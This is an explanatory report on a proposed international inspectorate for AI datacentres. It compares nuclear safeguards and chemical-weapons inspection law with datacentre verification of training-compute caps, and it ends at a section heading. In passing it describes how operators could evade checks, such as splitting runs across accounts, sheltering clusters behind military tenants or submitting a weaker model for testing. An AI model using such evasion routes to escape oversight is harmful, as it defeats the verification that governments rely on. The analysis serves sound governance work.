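# International inspection of AI datacentres: access rights, staffing and the move from peer review to surprise audits

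## What a datacentre inspectorate is

A datacentre inspectorate would be a standing international body whose inspectors have a legal right to enter the buildings where companies and governments train and run large AI systems. Inspectors would count the AI accelerators (specialised chips, such as GPUs, that perform the computation) at each site, and check whether anyone has moved or altered any of them and whether the chips are running work that an agreement forbids.

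No international body has this power today. In May 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* noted at the time that the IAEA's own record was mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still saying in February 2026 that the world may need "something like the IAEA", according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. A literature review, *International AI Institutions*, groups 49 proposals for new AI bodies under seven models, only one of which is enforcing standards or restrictions. So far, governments have issued a joint call for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, attributes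 to the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. The United States did not join, as Hallas (2026) reports in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*.

### Inside the building

From the outside, a large AI datacentre is a group of windowless halls beside an electrical substation. Inside are racks of servers, each with several accelerators (often eight) and an ordinary processor (CPU) that feeds them data. Fast network links join the servers so that thousands of accelerators can share one calculation. Nearly all the electricity the site uses becomes heat, so much of the plant is pumps, pipes and chillers. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that operators could report all of this in a hardware inventory covering chips, CPUs, server boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling. The supporting equipment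 matters because power and cooling limit how many accelerators a hall can run. For example, if an operator declared 10,000 chips in a hall equipped for 50,000, it would need to explain the difference.

These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the long calculation that turns a huge body of text, images or other data into a model. It produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

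Nobody knows for certain what a training run will produce until it is over, so regulators use its size as a stand-in for its risk. They measure size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation of the agreement becomes possible. Negotiators can write the threshold as a total (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second). The two are linked by time, since a run that needs C operations takes C / (N × r) seconds at a site with N chips that each do r useful operations per second.

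*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats 10²⁶ operations as the emerging regulatory standard for training runs. An Nvidia H100 chip at about 40 percent of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run of that size would take 29 days on 100,000 chips and almost eight years on 1,000. These figures are illustrative, and newer chips shorten both times, but they show why inspectors would care about big sites first, since a violator in a hurry needs a great many chips working together.

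Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases much of his case for inspection on the physical size of AI datacentres. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and he cites a forecast that another jump of that size is possible by 2030. Such a run would be hard to hide because it would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrow. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches over has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

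All this depends on frontier training staying big and concentrated. Belfield concedes that his scenarios lose much of their point if scaling fails, if algorithms come to need far less compute, or if developers learn to spread training across distant sites. Inspection could contribute to the last of these. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, warns in its *Summary* of a longer technical paper that watching only large datacentres gives cheaters a reason to split their training among small ones. It recommends tracking chips in preference to buildings, since many datacentres train no AI. Australia hosts 160 datacentres but has no frontier model, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*.

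### Inspection, monitoring, intelligence and testing

Datacentre inspection means sending people into the building. In MIRI's account, inspectors would count chips, examine them for tampering, audit the site's security and set up cameras, and they could start almost immediately with existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection "currently deployable"; its drawbacks are the labour it takes and the lack of monitoring between visits. The same paper reports that Miles Brundage and colleagues do not think the highest grade of AI audit is technically or organisationally feasible yet. That grade adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception.

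Remote monitoring replaces visiting inspectors with tools such as cameras, chips whose response time to a signal shows roughly where they are, and records of what each chip loads when it is switched on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established and invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively established and invasive only while technicians set it up.

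*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more ambitious design. A verifier monitors the cable that joins the datacentre to the outside world and stores a timestamped hash of everything that passes through it. The hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can rebuild the data. If the verifier later asks, the operator has to show that its declared work corresponds to exactly that traffic. The method is meant to expose undeclared computing. The paper does not address whether the declared work was permitted.

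Even with monitoring instruments installed, inspectors have to visit to confirm that the instruments are still there and that nobody has tampered with them. Belfield suggests that visits could consist of little more than opening randomly chosen racks to check that the monitoring hardware is intact.

National intelligence gathering needs no permission. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the early 1970s, Soviet objections ruled out site visits, so each side relied on satellites, seismographs and spies, which diplomats called "national technical means". A satellite can find a new datacentre hall and its substation, but it can't show what the chips are computing. Inspectors also use intelligence. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), international nuclear inspectors depend partly on voluntary tips from national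 agencies to learn where a secret plant might be.

Testing a finished model shows what that model can do. The US-China talks on AI fall under this kind of oversight. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes an exchange of testing practice and a channel for reporting incidents, but doesn't mention site visits. A test covers only the model that the developer hands over. MIRI raises the possibility that a developer could hand over a weaker one, and proposes running tests inside protected hardware that can confirm that the weights are the ones in use. It adds that as of 2026 AI capabilities are outpacing the evaluators. No test would reveal a second, undeclared model in the next hall, but an inspector would have a better chance of finding it.

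### From declaration to response

An inspectorate's work begins with a declaration, in which a state or operator lists its sites, chips and uses. Inspectors check the declaration and reach a finding, and governments then decide how to respond. In the nuclear version, as Baker describes it, states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors visit regularly to measure it, verify the layout of the plant and maintain surveillance equipment. Krawec explains that each facility lists its material by type, quantity, form and exact location, and the inspecting agency looks for losses by comparing the list with its own measurements.

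At a datacentre, the same cycle might start with an operator declaring 20,000 accelerators in 2,500 servers, all serving a chatbot (the numbers are invented). Inspectors count the servers, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, read the logs, and find that 80 servers are missing. The operator says it sent them away for repair. If it can't produce the shipping papers, the inspectors report that 640 accelerators are unaccounted for. That doesn't yet prove that a forbidden training run took place, and the inspectors should say so in their report.

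Belfield proposes that states that make advanced chips respond to violations by refusing to export them to any country out of compliance with the inspectorate's rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts nuclear exports. He argues that the penalty would be effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile. The penalty would have much less effect on a country that makes chips itself.

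*How to Catch a GPU* divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical means of checking. Most of the recent engineering papers cover the technical means. The institution is still missing, and the other parts depend on it. Krawec rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware declarations as low because they require a central body with the power to demand them. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as medium and a public database of open-source information as high, since independent researchers could build the database without asking anybody.

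### The IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is required by its statute to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. Belfield counted 178 member states in 2024. About once a year, the agency's safeguards department draws a conclusion on each state from states' reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources such as published material and information that states volunteer about one another. How far inspectors may go depends on which agreements the state has signed. According to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, the main difference is that the basic agreement gives access to declared facilities, while an Additional Protocol allows snap inspections at undeclared ones.

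The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does the corresponding work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Its inspectors verify the destruction of declared weapons and also visit ordinary chemical plants, because industry makes and uses some of the same substances. This may make it the closer model for AI, whose biggest sites belong to private firms with trade secrets to protect. Outside the nuclear field, Baker finds only two major arms control agreements since 1945 with verification requirements: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its parties have since abandoned.

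Belfield also points to a looser alternative, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. Their International AI Organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, as aviation and shipping bodies do, and leave each state to police its own companies. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA inspects the firms and facilities themselves.

### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have mostly made three complaints, which Belfield collects and answers.

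One objection to international inspection is that governments have no common view of the risk from advanced AI, whereas in 1957 they knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Belfield replies that the major states already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that systematic testing of models will supply the evidence that is still lacking. The first part of this reply is too optimistic, because states that agree AI could be dangerous may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into their datacentres.

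Baker could draw a better answer from nuclear history than the one he relies on, because the 1957 agreement was limited. The agency's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which Baker credits with convincing leaders that they had to do more, came in 1962. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, and the model agreement for full inspections dates from the early 1970s. The institution therefore existed before most of the consensus formed. That process took about fifteen years, and it is unclear whether AI will allow that much time.

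Belfield argues that inspectors can monitor the training of an AI model, much as the IAEA inspects uranium enrichment, because training takes enormous quantities of equipment and energy. Belfield accepts that the finished model is a file, which inspectors can't weigh as they can uranium. This approach therefore works only until training ends. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that nobody can recall a model's weights once they have left the provider's control. An inspectorate that arrives a month late may find every chip in place after the forbidden model has been moved to another continent.

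The reply also omits a physical difference between nuclear material and chips. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Inspectors cannot swab a room for traces of a chip that has been removed.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is sceptical of global control over AI. In РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), an interview with the Russian state news agency, he says the algorithmic world is too complex for anyone to grasp what is happening in Russia, China and the United States at once and claim to govern it. He would rather work with the leading companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, as his agency works with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom. His experience of inspection gives his doubts weight, but they concern governing algorithms, which is a much larger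 ambition than counting accelerators.

Before the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities, and Baker records that it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and North Korea left the agency in 1994. Governments learned from these failures and greatly strengthened the system after Iraq. Baker finds no known major failure in the system's strongest form, in which a state accepts both the basic agreement and the Additional Protocol. However, some failures may remain undetected, and the record comes from a small sample because there were at most a few serious attempts to cheat.

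According to Boston 25 News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*, Grossi's 2026 annual report to the UN General Assembly said that his inspectors were still waiting to return to Iran and had no oversight in North Korea. In Syria, the agency took until September 2026, after almost two decades of open questions, to report that the former government had been building a reactor configured to produce fissile material for possible use in weapons. Inspection has a good record where the host declares its sites and lets inspectors in, but it does poorly against secret sites and can do nothing when the host refuses entry. An AI inspectorate would have the same two weaknesses.

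### The dual-use problem

Probably the hardest part of an inspector's job is working out what a cluster is used for, and none of the three complaints addresses this. The same chips, with the same cooling, can train a model that reads medical scans or one that helps design a pathogen, so finding the hardware does not show how it is being used.

Nuclear inspectors also have to distinguish permitted from prohibited uses of the same technology, but their task is easier than a datacentre inspector's. Reactor fuel and bomb material both start as uranium, but an inspector can take a sample and measure how enriched it is. Most power reactors use uranium with less than 5 percent of the fissile isotope, while weapons use around 90 percent. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for telling what an AI accelerator is used for.

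Even telling training from inference is difficult. Most chips that run models can also train them, so an inspector can't tell by looking whether a hall only serves customers, as its operator may claim. One method MIRI lists is for operators to log their chips' activity for later audit, and for verifiers to re-run a fraction of it on hardware that both sides trust. Another is to classify the work from outside by its power draw and network traffic, because large-scale training needs heavy communication between chips. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help with this. But an operator could try to disguise the pattern, and MIRI doubts that indirect methods will work against a determined cheat.

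Even if they did hold up, the inspector would know that a large training run took place but not whether it produced the model that reads scans or the one that designs pathogens. This affects what negotiators should write into an agreement. Inspectors can check a cap on training compute without learning what any model is for, which also protects the operator's secrets. However, the cap would block a large medical model as well as a dangerous one.

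## Rights of access

An inspector checking a cap on training compute needs separate permissions to enter the site, walk down a particular aisle, read a log and leave a camera behind, and a host can grant some of these while refusing the rest. Negotiators have already divided up such permissions for nuclear inspection, where the IAEA's rights rest on two model texts that list what inspectors may do and where. INFCIRC/153, an IAEA circular from the early 1970s, sets out the basic safeguards agreement. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, INFCIRC/540, widens that agreement, and the IAEA (2026) treats the protocol as the standard for any state that already has the basic agreement.

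The datacentre column below is a suggestion. No treaty contains it.

| Right | Nuclear inspectors | Datacentre equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a place | Visit declared facilities and, under the protocol, any place on a declared site | Enter the halls, the substation and the loading dock |
| Move within it | Go to agreed "strategic points" on routine visits | Walk chosen aisles, open cages, look behind racks |
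| See records | Examine accounting and operating records, which the state must have kept for at least five years | Read the chip register, shipping papers, power readings and job logs |
| Interview staff | Neither text lists interviews | Question the technicians who install chips and the engineers who schedule jobs |
| Bring equipment | Use their own measuring and surveillance equipment | Carry serial-number scanners, power meters and a trusted computer |
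| Take samples or copies | Obtain duplicate samples of material and, under the protocol, swab surfaces for particles | Remove a chip for laboratory tests; copy logs or model weights |
| Leave devices behind | Install cameras and seals, if the state has agreed | Seal racks; mount cameras, power sensors and network recorders |

The missing right to interviews would be a bigger gap in a datacentre than in a reactor, because an operator can edit a log but the technician who moved the servers will remember doing it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a web version of MIRI's draft agreement from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow the international agency to interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. But those powers support a ban on certain research, and the article on chips doesn't mention them.

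The right to take copies is the hardest to carry over from nuclear inspection, because anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights has the model, whereas a swab from a centrifuge hall is worthless to a thief. The same web draft would require states to hand over checkpoints (saved copies of a model during and after training) whenever the agency asked for them in a monitored run. An inspector could often use a hash of the file instead, which is enough to recognise the weights if they turn up again. A hash can't be used to test what the model can do, so an agreement that provides for both recognition and testing would have to keep the copy on the host's premises.

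Nuclear inspectors may not operate a plant or tell its staff to do so. If they need a valve opened, they ask the operator. The same rule would suit a datacentre, where a wrong command could interrupt a service with millions of users. But the operator being inspected would then type the commands, so the inspector would need an independent way to check that the screen shows what the machine is doing.

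### Routine access under INFCIRC/153

On a routine visit, inspectors may only visit the strategic points and examine the records. The agency chooses these points from the plant's design information and agrees them with the state in a separate document. They are usually places to measure material or monitor it by camera. Together they must provide all the information needed for safeguards in normal conditions, so in theory inspectors never have a reason to go anywhere else. For a datacentre, the points might be the loading dock, the spares store, the main power meters, the network room and a few aisles.

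A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors can then compare what goes in with what comes out without studying the step itself. An AI company with an unusual server design could ask for the same treatment, and inspectors would record the chips, power and data entering and leaving the server room.

The agency normally gives a week's notice of routine visits, or 24 hours where the plant holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. It may make some routine visits unannounced.

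INFCIRC/153 also caps the amount of inspection, measured in man-days. A man-day is one inspector on site for up to eight hours. A reactor can receive at most 50 man-days of inspection a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the yearly ceiling is 450 man-days or 30 × √E, whichever is higher. E is the larger of the plant's inventory and its yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of 5 percent uranium counts as 2.5 effective kilograms. A plant with E = 400 can receive up to 600 man-days, and quadrupling E doubles that ceiling.

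AI negotiators could adopt this rule almost unchanged. They would weight chips by speed, as the MIRI draft does by counting in H100-equivalents, and let inspection increase more slowly than the size of the site. The nuclear version allows no more than one routine inspection a year at small sites, those below five effective kilograms.

If the state's explanations and the agency's routine visits don't provide enough information, the agency can ask for a special inspection to go beyond the strategic points. But it must first consult the state, and it gets the additional access "in agreement with the State". Disagreements go to a dispute procedure, or to the agency's governing board if the matter is urgent, so a government with something to hide can at least delay the inspection.

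### What Iraq changed

Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the Gulf War of 1991, exposed a gap in the inspectors' rights. Under INFCIRC/153, a routine inspector had no right to enter a building next door to the one on the list, even if it looked suspicious. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), a set of papers for the Senate, IAEA staff then worked for four years on the text that became the Additional Protocol. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Inspectors, who had mostly checked whether a declaration was correct, now also had to check whether it was complete.

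States that accept the protocol declare much more. They must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. They also report research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and their plans for the next ten years. Every quarter, they report exports of listed equipment. These declarations do not prove a violation, but a state with a hidden programme has to keep them consistent with each other and with outside information, because inspectors can compare them. An equivalent for AI would cover chip factories, orders for cooling equipment and planned datacentre halls.

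These declarations have a weakness that would matter more for AI. A state must report the relevant research that it funds, authorises or controls, but for sensitive private research without state backing, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. Most nuclear work has some government backing, but most frontier AI work does not, so an agreement that copied this wording would put the most important AI laboratories under the weaker duty.

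The protocol's new visits go by the name of complementary access. Inspectors may not use them to work mechanically through everything a state has declared, and what they may do depends on where they are:

- On a declared nuclear site they may go to any place, selectively, to check that nothing undeclared is there. They can look around, swab surfaces, use radiation detectors and apply seals.
- At other places on the state's list, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. They may also examine production and shipping records there.
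- At any other location the agency may ask to take environmental samples. Only if the samples fail to settle the question may inspectors look around and use detectors.

A state that is "unable" to provide access to the factory or the undeclared location can try to satisfy the agency by other means, and for the undeclared location it can also offer a neighbouring place. The protocol's right of access to an undeclared site is therefore closer to a right to request a swab sample than to the right to snap inspections anywhere that news reports often describe.

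AI accelerators leave no residue for inspectors to swab, so an AI agreement that copied the third rule would be of almost no use to them at an undeclared building. Its drafters would need another modest first step, perhaps measuring the power supply or looking at the cooling plant, with a right to open racks if the findings don't fit the owner's explanation.

The normal notice for complementary access is at least 24 hours. If inspectors are already on a site for another visit, they can ask to see any other place there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They give their reasons in writing and come during working hours. The state also gets a chance to explain an inconsistency first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In a datacentre, 24 hours is too short to strip a large hall of its servers but long enough to delete logs or send weights elsewhere.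 The two-hour rule looks more useful, but it requires inspectors to be on the site regularly for some other reason.

Access also depends on what counts as the site. Under the protocol, the state draws the boundary in its own design information, but it has to include installations that provide essential services to the facility. On an AI campus, the equivalent would be the substation, the chillers, the network building and the spares warehouse. Negotiators would have to settle in the text whether the site also includes a neighbouring hall with a different owner, because the owners will have good reason to dispute it afterwards.

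### Managed access

Managed access is entry under agreed limits that protect secrets while still letting inspectors answer their question. Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can request managed access to prevent the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. The state can tell the agency in advance where managed access may apply. The agency must also maintain a strict confidentiality regime, with rules for its staff and a procedure for breaches.

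Managed access lets the host conceal things from inspectors and influence how they carry out their checks. It differs from a refusal because the arrangements must still allow inspectors to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on at the location.

National security is not among the three grounds, but the American version of the protocol, in force since 2009, adds it. According to the U.S. State Department, the United States may manage access around activities of direct national security significance, a right that states without nuclear weapons don't have. It also has a stronger right, the National Security Exclusion, under which it alone decides whether the protocol applies to such activities at all. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States had no obligation to accept inspections. From 1967 on, it volunteered to accept them to show countries such as Germany and Japan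 that safeguards would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage.

This arrangement would fit AI badly. The strictest nuclear duties fall on states without nuclear weapons, but most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, which are both nuclear-weapon states. An AI inspectorate that gave them the same exclusions would have its weakest access rights in the countries it most needed to inspect.

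### One hall, three customers

Suppose a commercial datacentre has one hall with three customers (the numbers are invented). An AI company rents 4,000 accelerators in one cage. A bank has 40 racks of ordinary servers in another, and one server with eight accelerators for detecting fraud. A military customer has a room behind a locked door, with a 60-kilowatt electricity supply. The agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the inspectors want to know whether any of the three customers could have carried one out.

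Inspectors should have full physical access to the rented cluster. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip assumed earlier, 4,000 accelerators would reach the cap in about two years, so inspectors need to count the chips, read their serial numbers and see the job logs. They don't need prompts, training data, weights or the names of the AI company's own customers. The operator can turn off the screens and replace those names with codes. However, someone could then hide one large run by splitting it among several customer accounts. If several coded jobs look alike, inspectors should be able to ask who is behind those codes, without seeing the rest of the customer list. If the logs, power records and chip count agree, the inspectors can report that they found no run above the cap and that the records were consistent.

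Inspectors should have access to the bank's cage too, with the screens off and the disk labels covered. They need only check whether the racks contain more accelerators than the bank declared. The inspectors choose the racks, and a bank employee opens them. If 4 of the 40 racks contained undeclared accelerators, opening 10 at random would find at least one of them about 70 percent of the time, and opening 20 would raise this to 95 percent. The inspectors can report how many racks they opened and what was in them, but nothing about the bank's transactions, which should stay outside the inspection.

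The steel door can stay shut if the inspectors can examine the cables outside it. An accelerator and its share of the surrounding server draw roughly 1.25 kilowatts, so 60 kilowatts would run about 48 accelerators, which would need some 165 years to reach the cap. The inspectors have to see the electrical room to be sure there is no other supply, and they need a sealed meter to confirm that the room drew no more than 60 kilowatts between visits. They also have to check that no fast network link joins the room to the rented cluster. They can then report that the room was too small to break the rule by itself, without learning what the military does in it.

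If the military room instead had 5 megawatts of power, it could hold 4,000 accelerators and reach the cap in two years, like the cluster outside. Inspectors could not tell from power readings alone whether it had done so, and would need either logs they could trust or a look inside. If the customer refused both, they should report that they could not reach a conclusion about that room. A single verdict of "no violation found" for the whole building would hide this, so the inspectorate's rules should require a finding for each part.

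### Binding a private owner

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so an inspector relying on the treaty alone may have no power to enter a company's datacentre. The state therefore has to pass its own law to grant access. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and the provisions on inspecting private plants are now in the U.S. Code.

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections*, inspectors may visit a site only after the National Authority, a US government office, has given written notice to the site's owner and to whoever operates or occupies it. In a rented cluster, these could be several different companies. The notice includes the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the timing and the inspectors' names.

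Next the government asks for consent, and the owner or operator may refuse "for any reason or no reason". Under the U.S. Code's *Facility agreements*, no standing agreement for a particular plant may limit this right.

If the owner refuses consent, the government must ask a judge for a warrant. A routine inspection needs an administrative search warrant, which doesn't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. The judge must issue it promptly if an affidavit shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection, that the international inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure, and that the visit stays within the yearly limit, which for most commercial plants is one routine inspection per calendar year. A challenge inspection, made because another state suspects a breach, needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The hearing normally takes place without the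 owner. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection or refuses entry to the inspectors breaks the law.

This is a workable answer to the problem of private property, and an AI statute could follow the same steps. But the higher standard for challenge inspections could block some of them, because a foreign government's suspicion may rest on intelligence that it won't show to an American judge. Without that intelligence, there may be no probable cause.

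The scope of the search would need more rewriting. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors may examine anything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records, processes and vehicles. Unless the Convention requires it, they may not see financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, or sales data other than shipments. Shipment data would help trace chips, but the exclusion of research data could block access to training code and experiment logs, which are often the only evidence of what a cluster was doing. Since the exclusions give way only to treaty requirements, an AI treaty would have to name those records expressly.

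Samples may not leave the United States for analysis. If this rule applied to datacentres, a suspect chip would have to be tested in an American laboratory, and copied logs would probably have to be analysed there too. An international inspectorate would need people and equipment it trusted inside each major host country.

The President may also deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security, and he does not have to offer inspectors another way to answer their question. In the shared hall, he could use that power to protect one locked room and so keep inspectors out of the whole building, including the AI company's 4,000 accelerators. An operator who wanted to keep inspectors out might look for a military tenant. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring large clusters and secret military work to be in separate buildings, or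 by limiting any exception to the room that needs it.

### Article VII of the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stronger rights than any of these. All four named authors work at MIRI. Beyond inspection, their November 2025 draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Private owners could keep their chips, although some would have to move small clusters into larger datacentres and use them remotely.

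Article VII covers how the chips in those facilities are used. Parties accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage", and a technical body set up under the agreement chooses the methods. This body may station inspectors in the halls, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. It may also use mechanisms on the chips, including one that lets the agreement's Executive Council disable them remotely if it can't verify compliance. Operators declare what their chips are working on, and the body can have some of that work rerun to check the declaration.

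To make checking easier, the body may also limit the speed of the links between chips, the rate at which the chips calculate, or the numerical precision they use. With the methods of 2025, for example, chips connected by slow cables can still serve users but can't easily take part in a big training run. In effect, inspectors can then check the cables instead of interpreting the computation.

Under Article VII, if the technical body decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that it stays off. Losing the use of its chips gives the operator a strong reason to help the inspectors find an answer. In the nuclear system, by contrast, an unresolved question leads to more consultation while the plant keeps running.

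Scher and colleagues want people on site because they expect that chip owners could get round remote monitoring with today's technology. They think secure on-chip mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop, and until then they see only two choices, continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off. They cite as precedents the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without a federal inspector present. Private firms can therefore work under constant supervision, but in both cases their own government supervises them. The nearest international precedent they cite is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under it, inspectors were stationed outside the gates of former missile factories for years, where they weighed and sometimes X-rayed departing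 vehicles, but they never had the right to go inside.

Continuous presence would also be hard to authorise under the United States' system of inspection warrants. A warrant to inspect a chemical plant sets a date by which the inspection must end, and the supporting affidavit has to comply with the limit on routine visits. Keeping one inspector in a datacentre hall around the clock takes 1,095 man-days a year, about 22 times the IAEA's ceiling for a reactor. A licence that requires the operator of a large cluster to accept inspectors would probably be a better basis than a series of warrants.

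Paragraph 5 would let the technical body vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive facilities "might have" more automated verification, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around their visits. Scher and colleagues explain that this makes the agreement easier to accept for armies and intelligence agencies, which may not want any monitoring, but that inspectors would still have to verify that such sites do no dangerous AI work. They concede that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if countries see them as unfair.

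This gets much harder under a lower cap, as the 60-kilowatt military room shows. Its 48 accelerators were harmless when the limit was 10²⁶ operations. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴, so 48 would take about eight months, and inspectors could no longer clear the room with a power meter. The bank's one small server would also fall under the rules because of its neighbours, since the web version of the draft counts three eight-chip servers in the same building as a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues ask parties to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers in declared facilities, but they admit that separating them may be more trouble than monitoring a mixed hall.

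The web version doesn't explicitly promise less physical access at sensitive sites and has no remote switch, although its agency may also treat clusters differently according to their sensitivity. The November text is more realistic about what governments would sign, but it gives a cheating government an obvious place to put a forbidden project. Article VII's only safeguard against this is the shutdown rule, which requires a site to shut down if it can't give enough assurance through automated checks. A powerful state might not obey. The Executive Council that governs the agreement would at first consist of the United States and China, the two countries likely to have the largest sensitive sites.

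## Physical checks during a visit

Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, with eight to a server and four servers to a rack (the numbers are invented). The inspectors arrive with the building's drawings, the operator's chip register and the notes from the last visit. The operator's staff escort them throughout. By the end, the inspectors should know whether the declared chips are present and unaltered, and whether the site holds any undeclared ones.

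### Comparing the building with its drawings

Inspectors start with the building. The IAEA calls this step design information verification and does some of it during construction, to make sure that a plant has no hidden rooms or piping. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest the same check for datacentres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster. The working paper, from the American research organisation RAND, has not yet had formal peer review. Its lead author also wrote the study of nuclear verification cited above.

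The team would measure the halls, compare them with the plans, and then trace the power cables and coolant pipes. A hidden cluster of 1,000 accelerators would fill about 30 racks, draw about 1.3 megawatts and have to get rid of the same amount of heat. Its cables and pipes may be easier to find than its entrance, so the team could sensibly start at the substation and match every outgoing cable to something on the drawings.

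This check is much easier before the floors and walls go in. For datacentres built before an agreement takes effect, inspectors would have to rely on measurements and the builder's records. They would also need to repeat the check whenever the operator refits a hall for new chips.

### Counting racks and matching serial numbers

A team can count all 3,125 racks on foot. The accelerators are inside closed servers, so the inspectors count the servers and open some to confirm that each holds eight chips. Servers should stay in place during the count, because otherwise inspectors could count the same ones again in another hall. Tagging each rack and keeping someone at the loading dock would prevent this.

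Arms inspectors have done similar work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the field, cites New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that provided for 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted warheads on missiles and weapons on bombers. This task was narrow and highly structured, and the survey presents it as a good model for datacentres.

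Next, the inspectors compare the chips with the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the technical paper behind MIRI's summary, proposes that states register their AI chips and that inspectors confirm the presence of a random sample. Inspectors should look in the racks for a sample of registered chips to find any that are missing, and also check a sample of chips from the racks against the register to find any that are undeclared.

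A serial number is weak evidence of identity, because anyone can copy a label. An operator could ship a new accelerator to a secret site and put its number on a broken one. Scher and Thiergart call basic serial numbers "not adversarially robust" and would prefer an identifier that is hard to copy. This could be a secret cryptographic key inside the chip or a physical unclonable function, which identifies a chip by its tiny manufacturing variations. They think this would take one to three years to put in place. Many AI chips already have some version of such an identifier, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a determined state. Until a secure version is in place, inspectors could have a few of the sampled chips run a timed calculation, which would expose a dead or outdated one.

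The register would take work to build. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use. New chips are easier to track because they come from fewer than 20 factories.

### Opening a random sample

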